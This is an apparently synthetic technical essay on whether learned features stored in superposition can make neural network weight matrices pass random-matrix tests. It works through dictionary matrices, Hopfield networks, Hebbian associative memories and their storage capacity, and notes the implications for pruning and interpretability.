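# Can features in superposition look like random-matrix noise in weight spectra?

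## Features, superposition and the random-matrix baseline

Random-matrix theory is the branch of mathematics that describes large matrices with random entries. As such a matrix grows, the distribution of its singular values approaches a fixed curve, even though its individual entries are unpredictable. Physicists first used the theory for the energy levels of heavy nuclei, and researchers now apply it to the weight matrices of neural networks. A network begins training with random weights that match the theory, so a departure from the theory after training is a good sign that the network has learned something there. It is much less safe to infer that whatever still matches the theory is leftover noise, though many researchers do. A network can represent far more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property a direction that overlaps a little with the others, and a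 large number of such directions may look random.

### Many features in few dimensions

A layer of a network turns its input into a list of d numbers, the activation vector. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in this d-dimensional space. For example, a language model might have one feature for French text and another for questions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as a sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. The idea that networks represent features as directions is still a hypothesis, though it is well supported.

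A later layer can read feature i by taking the inner product of the activation vector with wᵢ. If the feature directions are orthogonal and have unit length, the result is exactly xᵢ, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal directions. Superposition means representing more than d features in directions that overlap slightly. The result is then xᵢ plus an error, which is the sum over every other active feature j of its strength xⱼ times the overlap of wᵢ and wⱼ. Elhage and colleagues call this error "interference".

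Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so overlaps are small when d is large. For d = 512, the typical overlap is 0.044. About 2.4% of random pairs overlap by more than 0.1 in absolute value, and only one pair in 200,000 by more than 0.2. The number of directions that can fit with every pairwise overlap below a fixed threshold grows exponentially with d.

Small overlaps would still add up to a large error if most features were active at once, so superposition depends on sparse activity. The errors have random signs, so k other active features of unit strength produce a typical error of √(k/d). With d = 512 and ten features active, that is 0.14 against a signal of 1. With 500 active, the error is 0.99, almost as large as the signal. The total number of features, n, matters much less. If a layer holds 10,000 features and an input activates ten of them, the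 largest false reading among the 9,990 inactive features will be around 0.54, so a threshold a little above that removes nearly all the errors and keeps the real signals. More generally, compressed sensing theory guarantees that a sparse vector can be recovered from a small multiple of k·log(n/k) measurements, and k·log(n/k) is only 69 in this example.

Elhage and colleagues observed superposition emerge in a small network trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

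The average overlap between a network's feature directions can't show whether they were learned or random, because random directions already have nearly the lowest average overlap possible. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a classical result called the Welch bound, which states that among n unit vectors in d dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For 10,000 vectors in 512 dimensions, this is 0.043. The same bound holds for the root-mean-square overlap, which is 0.044 for random directions. Careful placement can therefore barely lower the average, though it can reduce the largest overlaps, which reach about 0.24 among 10,000 random directions. Liu and colleagues also measured overlaps in the output matrices of four open families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), treating each token as a feature, and found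 that the mean squared overlap roughly follows 1/d. These models do represent many more tokens than they have dimensions, but random directions would also give 1/d.

Superposition is also easy to confuse with polysemanticity, which is when a neuron responds to several unrelated properties. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A network may have fewer features than dimensions and place them in orthogonal directions that don't line up with the neurons. A rotation could then align each feature with its own neuron, which is impossible with 10,000 features in 512 dimensions.

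### Dictionary matrices and connection matrices

Features enter the weights in two ways. One is through a dictionary matrix, a d × n matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The token embedding of a language model is a dictionary matrix if tokens count as features. So is the matrix W in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses n inputs into d dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses "dictionary" in the same sense, calling W a dictionary when a few of its columns, added with non-negative coefficients, approximate any vector of interest.

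A connection matrix maps input features to output features. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) gives the standard form, a weighted sum of outer products:

W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼuᵢᵀ

Here uᵢ is the direction of an input feature, vⱼ is the direction of an output feature, and αᵢⱼ is the strength of the association between them. If the input directions are nearly orthogonal, multiplying W by uᵢ gives approximately the sum of the vⱼ associated with it, each weighted by αᵢⱼ. A transformer's query, key and value matrices are connection matrices in this sense, as are the layers of an ordinary feedforward network.

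The features in an embedding matrix are easy to see because each token has its own column. A connection matrix mixes its associations together. If a 512 × 512 matrix stores 10,000 associations, each of its 262,144 entries is a sum of 10,000 small contributions, and no row or column belongs to any one association. The spectrum of a dictionary matrix depends on one set of directions and their lengths, while that of a connection matrix depends on two sets of directions, the strengths of the associations, and which inputs go with which outputs.

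The standard toy models of superposition train dictionary matrices, but most random-matrix tests on real networks use connection matrices. A result about dictionary matrices therefore does not apply to connection matrices without a further argument.

### What singular values record

Every matrix W has a singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ. Vᵀ rotates the input, S stretches it along perpendicular axes, and U rotates the result. The stretching factors are the singular values, and the columns of U and V are the left and right singular vectors. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of WWᵀ and, apart from zeros, of WᵀW.

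For a dictionary matrix W with one column wᵢ per feature, WWᵀ is the sum of the outer products wᵢwᵢᵀ. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. WWᵀ has only three eigenvalues for these five features, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and relabelling the features does not change them. Multiplying W on the right by an n × n rotation, where n is the number of features, also leaves its singular values unchanged, even though it can turn every column into a mixture of all the old ones. Ivanov and colleagues therefore warn that two models can have similar spectra and very different arrangements of features.

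Sparsity does not enter this calculation, because it describes how often the inputs xᵢ differ from zero. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses separate notation for the mean number of active features, which characterises the data, and the lengths of the columns of W, which determine how many features the network represents. Training on sparse data can lead a network to keep more columns at a useful length, but after training the spectrum depends only on the strengths and directions of the features. In the pentagon example with unit vectors, both singular values are 1.58, and they stay the same even if the network receives dense inputs that make its readings worthless. The network that kept only two orthogonal features also has two equal singular values, both 1, so here the spectra with and without superposition differ only in overall scale. In frame theory, such evenly spread sets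 of directions are called tight frames.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Using random matrices as a baseline requires a model of how noise and learning combine. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, write a weight matrix as a random part plus a signal part. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, treat pure randomness as a "zero information hypothesis" and look for deviations from it. Both approaches work well if the signal consists of a few strong directions on top of the noise. With superposition, the signal may have the same spread-out form as the noise.

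The basic prediction is the Marchenko–Pastur law. Take an N × M matrix, with N at least as large as M, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ². As the matrix grows, its singular values s fill a band with density

P(s) = √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (πMσ²s)

between the edges s₋ = σ(√N − √M) and s₊ = σ(√N + √M), with nothing outside. For a square matrix the lower edge is zero and the curve is a quarter of a circle (or of an ellipse, depending on the scale of the axes), hence the name quarter-circle law. A 512 × 512 matrix with entries of variance 1/512 has its band from 0 to 2. A 512 × 10,000 matrix with the same variance, the shape of a dictionary of 10,000 roughly unit-length directions, has its band from 3.42 to 5.42. A tight frame of that size would instead have all 512 singular values at 4.42.

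A matrix passes this test when the histogram of its singular values follows the curve. A matrix that passes stretches different directions as unevenly as a matrix with independent entries would. Its entries may still be dependent, because the test doesn't use the singular vectors, and replacing them with any others would leave the fit unchanged. The entries may also carry information. The law holds for practically any distribution of independent entries with finite variance, including fair coin flips, and a well-compressed file looks very much like a series of coin flips. A matrix of +1s and −1s that encodes a compressed encyclopedia would therefore fit the curve well.

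Researchers also have some freedom in how they apply the law to trained networks. For an untrained layer, the curve has no free parameters. For a trained one, Thamm and colleagues set the lower edge to the smallest observed singular value and fit the upper edge and the variance, so the curve describes only part of the spectrum. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) instead shuffles the entries of the trained layer and uses the result as the baseline, which keeps the histogram of the entries but destroys their arrangement.

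### Spikes above the edge

The second test is whether any singular values lie above the upper edge. Researchers call these values spikes and the band below them the bulk. In a finite matrix, the largest value varies slightly around the edge by chance, following the Tracy–Widom distribution. Martin and Mahoney put this variation at about 0.02 or less in the largest eigenvalue for the layers they studied, which had at least 400 or so columns. A value well above this range is hard to explain by chance.

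The absence of spikes is harder to interpret, because a real signal can be too weak to produce one. Adding a single outer product of strength θ to the 512 × 512 noise matrix above, whose band ends at 2, produces a spike near θ + 1/θ if θ is greater than 1. A signal of strength 3, for example, appears at 3.33. If θ is 0.9, no singular value leaves the band, and in the limit of large matrices the top singular vector has no overlap with the signal. This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the corresponding threshold for covariance matrices, σ²(1 + √c), where c is the ratio of the two dimensions. It describes the outliers as structured, task-relevant directions and the bulk as noise-like.

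The description of the outliers is reasonable, but the description of the bulk requires a further inference, because passing the test only means that no single direction rises above the threshold. The theory behind the threshold also assumes a few signals in independent noise, so it does not apply to a matrix made up of thousands of learned components of similar strength.

### Spacings between neighbours

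A third test ignores the overall shape of the spectrum and looks at the gaps between neighbouring singular values. The first step, called unfolding, rescales the values so that the average gap is 1 everywhere. For a random real matrix the gaps t then follow, to a close approximation, the Wigner surmise:

P(t) = (πt/2) · exp(−πt²/4)

The density falls to zero at t = 0, so neighbouring values seem to repel each other. Only 0.8% of gaps are shorter than 0.1, compared with 9.5% for points scattered independently along a line.

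The spacing test is the easiest of the four to pass and the least informative. Thamm and colleagues value it because it is universal, meaning that it holds for a wide range of random matrices, whatever the shape of their overall spectrum. This universality also makes it insensitive to structure. Unfolding deliberately removes the overall shape, and nearly any matrix without special symmetries or separate blocks is expected to show the repulsion that remains. For example, *Universal Correlations and Power-Law Tails in Financial Covariance Matrices* (2009) compares covariance matrices of financial data with random ensembles and finds power-law tails in the overall spectrum, a departure from the simple noise model, while the local statistics still follow the universal predictions. A matrix that fails the spacing test is certainly unusual, but passing it rules out very little.

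### The entries of singular vectors

The Porter–Thomas test examines the singular vectors rather than the singular values. In a random matrix with M columns, the entries of each right singular vector follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√M. For M = 512 this is 0.044, which is also the typical overlap of two random directions, because an entry of a unit vector is its overlap with a coordinate axis. Thamm and colleagues compare the entries of each vector with this Gaussian using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between two cumulative distributions. They take a large p-value to indicate that the vector contains only noise, and a small one to indicate stored information.

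The coordinate axes here are the neurons of the preceding layer, so a vector that passes the test shows no visible preference for particular neurons. That would be informative if features lined up with neurons, but often there is no reason to expect this. Elhage and colleagues note that one can apply a random invertible transformation to a word embedding, undo it in the weights that follow, and obtain an identical model, so the axes of that space have no special meaning. A meaningful direction then looks Gaussian after a random rotation. Singular vectors are also poor stand-ins for features in superposition, because they are orthogonal and at most d of them have non-zero singular values in a d × n dictionary, while there are more than d features.

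The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also has modest statistical power. With 512 entries, it rejects at the usual 5% level only when the largest gap between the two cumulative curves is at least about 0.06. Ten unusual entries can directly move the curve by about 0.02, so a vector with a mild preference for ten neurons will usually pass.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Features in superposition look like noise" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

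The weak claim is that a given test fails to reject randomness on a matrix that contains learned features. One example is enough to establish this for any one test, and the test may be at fault. Thamm and colleagues acknowledge one such case, in which a network learns to copy another network with random weights.

The spectral claim is a mathematical claim that, as a matrix built from features grows, the distribution of its singular values converges to that of a noise matrix. If this holds for some class of matrices, better statistics will not help distinguish them from noise using only the density of their singular values. The singular vectors, individual entries and finer details of the spectrum could still differ from those of noise.

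The strong claim is that no test using only the matrix could find the features. This would require the matrix to be indistinguishable from independent noise in every respect. Even then, the features might be recoverable with other information. Someone who already knows the directions uᵢ and vⱼ can compute vⱼᵀWuᵢ to check whether the association is there. With a large sample of activations, it is also possible to look for the directions by sparse coding, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) recommends because the directions are unknown in practice.

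The weak claim is enough to cause problems for pruning. Storing only the 50 largest singular values of a 512 × 512 matrix, with their vectors, takes about a fifth of the space, and random-matrix theory seems to offer a principled cutoff. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) bases its pruning on that law, and *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) uses spikes in the covariance of activations to decide which directions to keep when compressing language models. But if the bulk contains learned features, cutting at its edge deletes them, whether or not a better test could have found them. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) reports that removing small singular values from a fine-tuned model significantly degrades it.

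Interpretability research can still succeed if the weak claim, or even the spectral one, is true, as long as some other property of the weights reveals the features. Researchers at Goodfire work on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's weights into components that do separate jobs and checks them by switching components off while the network runs. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies a related obstacle. Because directions overlap, a matrix also seems to connect unrelated features, and these spurious connections make it hard to read circuits from weights. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread measured how such connections affect the training loss of a real transformer and found helpful and harmful ones at every magnitude, so size alone cannot separate them. But that study used the model's loss as well as its weights,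 and the strong claim, if true, would rule out only methods that use nothing but the weight matrix.

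## Theory: matrices built only from features that have random-matrix spectra

One way to examine the spectral claim is to build a matrix from learned content, with no added noise, and work out its spectrum. The four matrices below all do something useful, and each passes at least some of the random-matrix tests. They also depend on assumptions, some quite fragile, that a trained network may not meet.

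### A dictionary of random directions

Suppose each of 4,096 features has a random direction in 512 dimensions, made by drawing 512 independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling them to a vector of length 1. The dictionary matrix W contains only these feature directions, but its entries are almost exactly independent, with variance 1/512. The Marchenko–Pastur law therefore applies, and the eigenvalues of WWᵀ fill the band from (√8 − 1)² to (√8 + 1)², or 3.34 to 14.66, where 8 is the number of features per dimension.

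The mean eigenvalue is exactly 8, because the eigenvalues add up to the total squared length of the columns. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) uses this average to model superposition, treating WWᵀ as a multiple of the identity when there are many more features than dimensions. In a single matrix with 8 features per dimension, though, the largest eigenvalue is 4.4 times the smallest. With 100 features per dimension, the ratio falls to 1.5.

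The eigenvalues' spread around their mean comes from the overlaps. The squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of all squared overlaps, including each feature's overlap with itself. For random directions, the eigenvalues have a standard deviation of 2.8. Slightly smaller overlaps can remove this spread entirely. In a tight frame of the same size, the typical overlap is 0.041 instead of 0.044, and every eigenvalue is 8.

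The random dictionary also has no spikes, and its spacings follow the Wigner surmise. The entries of its left singular vectors have exactly the distribution that the Porter–Thomas test checks for, because random directions favour no axis. The only difference from a matrix of independent Gaussians is that all 4,096 columns have length 1, whereas the lengths of Gaussian columns would vary by about 3%.

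This dictionary works well as a code. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves that, for a Gaussian random dictionary, thresholding inner products correctly identifies every possible set of up to about √(d/log n) active features. Ignoring constant factors, that is about eight features in this example. For randomly chosen sets, the paper proves recovery of on the order of d/log n features, or about 62 here, though that proof is for dictionaries that are nearly tight and have small overlaps.

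Feature directions can be chosen at random, as long as they are different enough to tell apart and the rest of the network uses the same ones. A matrix built from them may look random, but replacing it with another random matrix would remove the features the rest of the network uses. Similarly, a list of telephone numbers may look random, but if it were replaced with another random list, calls would no longer reach the right people.

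### The Hopfield network

A Hopfield network is a model of memory from the 1980s. It has N neurons, each with the value +1 or −1, and a matrix of couplings between them. At each step, every neuron takes the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. A pattern is a list of N signs, and the network has stored a pattern if it stays in that state and returns to it from nearby states. The standard way to store K patterns ξ₁, …, ξ_K is the Hebbian rule, which adds one outer product per pattern:

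Γ = (1/N) Σ ξₖξₖᵀ

*The importance of being empty* (Agliari, Fachechi and Luongo, 2025) gives the limiting spectrum for random patterns. With K patterns, N neurons and load α = K/N, a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues are zero, and the rest follow the Marchenko–Pastur law between (1 − √α)² and (1 + √α)². For example, with 1,000 neurons and 100 patterns, 900 eigenvalues are zero and the other 100 lie between about 0.47 and 1.73.

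This network retrieves its patterns reliably. Multiplying a stored pattern by Γ gives back the pattern plus interference from the other 99, and the interference at each neuron has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A neuron takes the wrong sign only if the interference opposes its stored value and is larger than 1, which happens to fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Retrieval works up to a load of about 0.138.

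The 900 zeros show that the network holds 100 patterns, but any other 100 random patterns, including bad ones, would give the same histogram. Agliari and colleagues also study a network built from M noisy copies of each pattern, which stores the average of the copies instead of the true pattern. If the noise flips a fraction (1 − r)/2 of the entries, the band keeps its shape but is scaled by r² + (1 − r²)/M. At r = 0 the copies are random and unrelated to the patterns, and the factor is 1/M. The spectra of a network with 100 good memories and a network with 100 averages of pure noise therefore differ only in scale. The scale doesn't affect how the network behaves, because the neurons use only the signs of their inputs.

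A change of convention can affect the spectrum more than that. *Sparse Representations, Inference and Learning* (Lauditi, Troiani and Mézard, 2023) defines the network without self-coupling, so the diagonal of the matrix is zero. Every diagonal entry of Γ equals α, so removing the diagonal lowers every eigenvalue by α, which is 0.1 in this example. The 900 zero eigenvalues move to −0.1, and fitting the standard curve without allowing for the shift would give a bad fit for reasons unrelated to memory.

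The Hopfield result covers only the density of the eigenvalues. The gaps between eigenvalues and the entries of the eigenvectors should also look random once the zero eigenvalues are left out, since the patterns form a matrix of independent entries, but that takes a separate argument. More importantly, the network isn't in superposition in the strict sense, because it has only 100 patterns in 1,000 dimensions. Retrieval breaks down long before the patterns outnumber the neurons.

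### A connection matrix with random embeddings

A connection matrix can store many more associations than it has dimensions if the network only needs to pick the right output from a fixed list. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give every input token a random unit direction uᵢ and every output token a random unit direction vᵢ. They then form the Hebbian matrix

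W = Σ vᵢuᵢᵀ

with one term per association. To look up input i, the network computes vⱼᵀWuᵢ for every output j and picks the largest. Nichani and colleagues prove that this works for a number of associations nearly proportional to d². They also point out that a single step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces exactly this matrix, so it is not just a mathematician's invention.

For example, with d = 512 and p = 5,120, the matrix stores ten associations per dimension. The correct output scores 1, give or take 0.14. The wrong outputs score around zero, and the largest of these 5,119 scores is typically about 0.57. The matrix should therefore give the right answer for more than 99% of inputs.

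W also looks very much like noise. Each entry is a sum of 5,120 small independent products, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian. Gaussian entries alone don't make W a Gaussian random matrix, because the entries could still depend on each other. With the output directions fixed, each column of W is a random mixture of all of them. The mixing coefficients for different columns are independent if the input directions are Gaussian, and very nearly independent if they have unit length. Entries in the same column still depend on each other, with covariance proportional to Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ.

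This is the random dictionary again, now with p/d features per dimension. Its eigenvalues range from 0.47 to 1.73 times their mean when p = 10d, and from 0.81 to 1.21 times their mean when p = 100d. As p/d grows, the matrix approaches a multiple of the identity, the dependence vanishes, and W approaches a Gaussian matrix.

Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2025), in *Distribution of singular values in large sample cross-covariance matrices*, derived the singular values of the same kind of matrix to help statisticians discount noise in covariance estimates. Estimating the covariance between two sets of variables means adding up one outer product per sample, and the result has non-zero singular values by chance even when the two sets are unrelated. With associations in place of samples, their formula applies to the Hebbian matrix and gives a largest singular value about 4.5% above the Gaussian edge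 at p = 10d and 0.5% above it at p = 100d.

So the same matrix is pure noise in one application and a functioning memory in another, depending on whether some other part of the system uses the directions uᵢ and vᵢ. This can't be determined from the matrix alone.

The eigenvalues of W can also resemble those of a random matrix. W is square but not symmetric, so its eigenvalues are complex numbers and differ from its singular values. The eigenvalues of a large matrix with independent entries fill a disc in the complex plane evenly, a result called the circular law. *Spectral density of correlated random matrices and nonmonotonic stability* (Tomoto and Teramae, 2026) calculates the eigenvalue density for a memory that stores pairs of random keys and values. If each key is independent of its value, the density approaches the circular law as the number of pairs per dimension grows. If there are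 fewer pairs than dimensions, the matrix has a block of zero eigenvalues, as in the Hopfield network.

Each association has a strength of 1, which is too weak to produce a spike. With 5,120 associations, the band of singular values ends near 6.3 in the Gaussian approximation, and an outer product needs a strength of about 3.2 to stand out from it. Each association is hidden by the other 5,119, which are just as meaningful, whereas in the usual theory a weak signal is hidden by noise. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the Marchenko–Pastur edge to divide attention weights into signal and noise, but warns that this is a proxy and does not prove that everything below the edge is noise, because trained weights are not Gaussian and may have heavy tails. The Hebbian matrix gives a reason for the same caution even when the weights are Gaussian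 and the fit is excellent.

The Porter–Thomas test can't distinguish these matrices from Gaussian noise either. If we rotate all the input directions together, they are still independent random directions, so the rotated matrix is just as likely as the original. This rotation invariance makes the right singular vectors uniformly random, as they are for Gaussian noise. The same argument applies to the output directions and the left singular vectors. It holds for any number of associations, even five, so any difference from Gaussian noise must be in the singular values.

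### A student of a random teacher

In the most extreme example, which Thamm and colleagues concede, a student network copies a random teacher of the same architecture. They write that random-matrix analysis can't locate what the student has learned, even if it succeeds perfectly.

If the student ends up with the teacher's weights, the strong claim is true for its weight matrix. Those weights are independent random draws, so they follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, the Wigner surmise and the Porter–Thomas distribution, and they will pass any other test of randomness at the usual rate. Yet in a 512 × 512 layer, the student has learned 262,144 numbers, all of which matter.

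Even the change during training looks random. The student started from random weights that were independent of the teacher's. The difference between two independent Gaussian matrices is another Gaussian matrix with twice the variance, so its singular values follow a quarter-circle law with its upper edge at 2.83 instead of 2. Someone with a copy of the starting weights could tell that training had changed them a lot, but would find no structure in the change.

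However, this example is less relevant to superposition than the others. A random teacher needn't represent more features than it has dimensions, or anything a person would recognise as a feature. The example proves the more general point that learned content can look like noise.

Thamm and colleagues accept the example but argue that it doesn't apply to the networks they study. They think image classifiers learn a rule that fits in a low-rank matrix, which is added to the random weights left over from initialisation. Whether that is right depends on the task. Suppose the 5,120 inputs of the Hebbian matrix had only ten different outputs, like the ten classes of a standard image dataset. All the terms with the same output would combine, so W would have ten large singular values of around 23, which would appear as spikes, and the rest would be zero. With a different output for each input, the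 same rule gives a full band and no spikes. Recognising ten kinds of object is closer to the first case, and remembering thousands of unrelated facts is closer to the second, so I would not expect a test that works on image classifiers to work equally well on language models.

### Why singular vectors mix features

One might hope to find the features by looking at the singular vectors one at a time. In the random dictionary this fails, because each singular vector is a mixture of all the features. If a is a left singular vector of W with singular value s, then

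a = (1/s²) Σ (wᵢ·a) wᵢ

and all 4,096 features contribute to the sum. A typical feature overlaps with a by 0.044, no more than with a random direction. Even the best-aligned feature usually reaches only about 0.17, which accounts for 3% of the vector's squared length.

This happens because the features are equally strong. The right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, the table of overlaps between features, with ones along the diagonal. If one diagonal entry were much larger than the others, one eigenvector would be concentrated on that feature. When the diagonal entries are all equal, the thousands of small overlaps determine the eigenvectors, which are mixtures of features. A single feature stands out as a spike only if its squared length exceeds 1 + √(n/d). In this example, it would have to be 1.96 times as long as the others.

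The same thing happens in the Hebbian connection matrix. Each right singular vector is a weighted sum of all 5,120 input directions, so each of its entries is a sum of thousands of small terms and looks Gaussian. For random directions, rotation invariance makes this exact.

Mixing can probably hide features that are far from Gaussian. Suppose each of the 4,096 features used only five of the 512 neurons. A single feature direction would fail the Porter–Thomas test badly, since 507 of its entries would be zero. But each neuron would be used by about 40 features, and a singular vector that mixed thousands of features should still have roughly Gaussian entries. Because the test is applied to singular vectors, it can miss that each feature favors particular neurons.

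| Matrix | Marchenko–Pastur curve | Spikes | Spacings | Vector entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary, 8 features per dimension | Fits | None | Fit | Gaussian |
| Hopfield matrix, load 0.1 | Fits, apart from the 90% of zeros | None | Should fit without the zeros | Should be Gaussian without the zeros |
| Hebbian connection matrix | Fits better as p/d grows | None for large p/d | Fit | Gaussian |
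| Perfect copy of a random teacher | Fits | None | Fit | Gaussian |

### How much depends on the assumptions

The dictionary, the Hopfield network and the Hebbian connection matrix are all built from directions that are independent, equally likely to point anywhere in the space, and equal in strength. Trained features are unlikely to satisfy any of these conditions exactly, and the size of the effect depends greatly on which condition fails.

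A direction that all the features share is easy to detect in the spectrum. Suppose each feature in the random dictionary has 1% of its squared length along one common direction. Two features then overlap by 0.01 on average, which is too small to notice next to the typical random overlap of 0.044. But the contributions from all 4,096 features add up, and WWᵀ has a spike at about 50, far above the edge of the band at 14.66. In the limit of large matrices, an average overlap of 0.0007 is enough to produce a spike.

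Relationships between a few features are much harder to see in the spectrum. Suppose the 4,096 features come in 2,048 pairs, with an overlap of 0.5 within each pair and random directions otherwise. Interpretability researchers would consider this a lot of structure, but the band only widens from 3.34–14.66 to about 3.0–15.7. Someone who fits the edge and the variance to the data, as Thamm and colleagues do for trained layers, could easily miss the widening.

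Real features probably have some of both kinds of structure. Correlations in the data lead to "semantically rich feature geometry", according to the title of a paper listed in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). If related features end up in related directions, the effect on the spectrum depends mainly on whether the relationships are local or extend across thousands of features.

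For a connection matrix to follow the circular law, its input and output directions also have to be independent of each other. Tomoto and Teramae's formula covers the case where each key has a correlation τ with its value. With ten key-value pairs per dimension and τ = 0.5, the eigenvalues fill an ellipse centred at 1.74 instead of the circular law's disc of radius 1 around zero. A matrix that mostly maps features to similar features would therefore have a quite different spectrum from one that maps them to unrelated features.

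The assumption that all features are equally strong may be the least realistic. *Birth of a Transformer* proves that gradient descent with fixed embeddings produces a weight matrix that is a weighted sum of outer products, plus what remains of the initial random matrix. The gradient for each association is proportional to how often the input token occurs and to the current error in the predicted probability, so associations for common tokens grow faster at first.

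When the strengths α₁, …, αₚ are unequal, W looks Gaussian roughly when the effective number of associations, (Σαᵢ²)²/Σαᵢ⁴, is much larger than d. Moderate variation has little effect. If 5,120 strengths are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the effective number is still about 3,970. But word frequencies fall off roughly as one over their rank, and if the strengths do the same, the effective number is 2.5. The spectrum then has a long tail of large singular values and does not resemble a Marchenko–Pastur band.

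That calculation is most relevant to the start of training. Once the network predicts well after common tokens, their gradients shrink, while rare tokens still have large errors to correct. The strengths should therefore become more even. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, the lengths of the trained feature directions cluster around 0 and 1, although more frequent features tend to be longer. Lengths near 1 would be even enough to keep individual features from producing spikes, but this evidence covers only dictionary matrices.

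Random-matrix theory can also describe matrices built from features of unequal strength. *Superposition of Random Plane Waves in High Spatial Dimensions* (Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine, Fedeli and Fyodorov, 2022) studies matrices built from random directions with random weights, and notes that these already appear in Marchenko and Pastur's 1967 paper. The spectra of these matrices are also predictable, but have different shapes from the standard curve. If the standard curve doesn't fit, a researcher could therefore choose a more flexible one that does, and features of unequal strength would again look like noise.

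Finally, independent random features of equal strength don't guarantee a random-looking spectrum, because the spectrum also depends on the rule that combines them. In *A spectral approach to Hebbian-like neural networks*, Agliari, Fachechi and Luongo (2024) analyse a family of storage rules for the Hopfield network with a parameter t. At t = 0 the rule is Hebbian. As t grows, the rule increasingly corrects for overlaps between patterns, and in the limit it becomes the projection rule, which can store as many patterns as there are neurons. Changing t leaves the eigenvectors the same but changes each Hebbian eigenvalue λ to (1 + t)λ/(1 + tλ). For 100 random patterns in 1,000 neurons, the band of non-zero eigenvalues narrows from 0.47–1.73 at t = 0 to 0.91–1.04 at t = 10. Under the projection rule, all 100 non-zero eigenvalues equal 1, so the spectrum no longer follows the Marchenko–Pastur curve,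 even though the patterns are just as random.

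## Theory and simulation: weights that store the most associations

There is no particular reason to expect training to produce the Hebbian matrix, since other weights would avoid some of its errors. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) therefore studies the maximum number of associations a d × d matrix can store, and the singular values of a matrix at that limit. It predicts that these singular values follow the quarter-circle law, as they do for a square matrix of Gaussian noise.

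### How many associations fit

The task is the lookup from the previous section, with p inputs and a different target output for each. A matrix W stores the associations if, for every input uᵢ, the target score vᵢᵀWuᵢ is larger than every other score vⱼᵀWuᵢ, so a single wrong answer counts as failure.

The difficulty depends on the load, α = p log p / d². A matrix chosen without regard to the pairs ranks any given target first with probability 1/p. If the inputs were independent, it would get all p right with probability e^(−p log p), and there are only d² weights to adjust to improve on that probability.

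*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for large d, some matrix stores every association at any load below 1/2, and no matrix does at any load above 1/2. The Hebbian matrix stores every association only up to a load of 1/8. With d = 1000, a load of 1/2 means about 46,500 associations and a load of 1/8 about 13,200. The earlier example of 5,120 associations in 512 dimensions has a load of 0.17, so the Hebbian matrix should get about 20 of them wrong, while a better matrix could store them all.

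These thresholds are limits for large d, and real matrices approach them slowly. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices with d between 24 and 512 and found that they stored more than the limit predicts. Extrapolating the measured thresholds to infinite d gave 0.50 ± 0.01. Convergence is slow because the usual approximation for the largest competing score is too high at finite sizes. For the largest of p = 46,500 standard Gaussian numbers, the approximation √(2 log p) gives 4.64, but the typical value is only about 4.2. The targets therefore don't have to be raised as high as the limit assumes.

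Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a corrected threshold, d² = p(2 log p − 3 log log p), and their simulations fit it well, with a slope of −2.97 where the formula has −3. For d = 1000, the formula gives about 66,700 associations, 43% more than the simple threshold. Both figures are approximate because the conjecture leaves out smaller terms that could still matter at this size.

### Why the Hebbian matrix falls short

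A short calculation explains both thresholds. For any matrix W, the sum of all the target scores equals the entry-by-entry inner product of W with the Hebbian matrix H = Σ vᵢuᵢᵀ. If we scale W so that its non-target scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average target score is at most d/√p, and only a multiple of H reaches this maximum. Each target score must also exceed its largest competing score, which is about √(2 log p). So d/√p must be at least √(2 log p), which means the load is at most 1/2.

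The calculation assumes that W can't lower the competing scores much, which is the hard part to prove. But it shows that the Hebbian matrix already has the highest possible average target score. Its target scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 1, so the lowest of the p target scores is about √(2 log p) below the average. For that target to outscore its competitors too, the average has to be twice as high, which lowers the maximum load by a factor of four, to 1/8. At loads between 1/8 and 1/2, the Hebbian matrix gets most inputs right in the limit, but not all. With 46,500 associations at d = 1000, it would get roughly 60% right.

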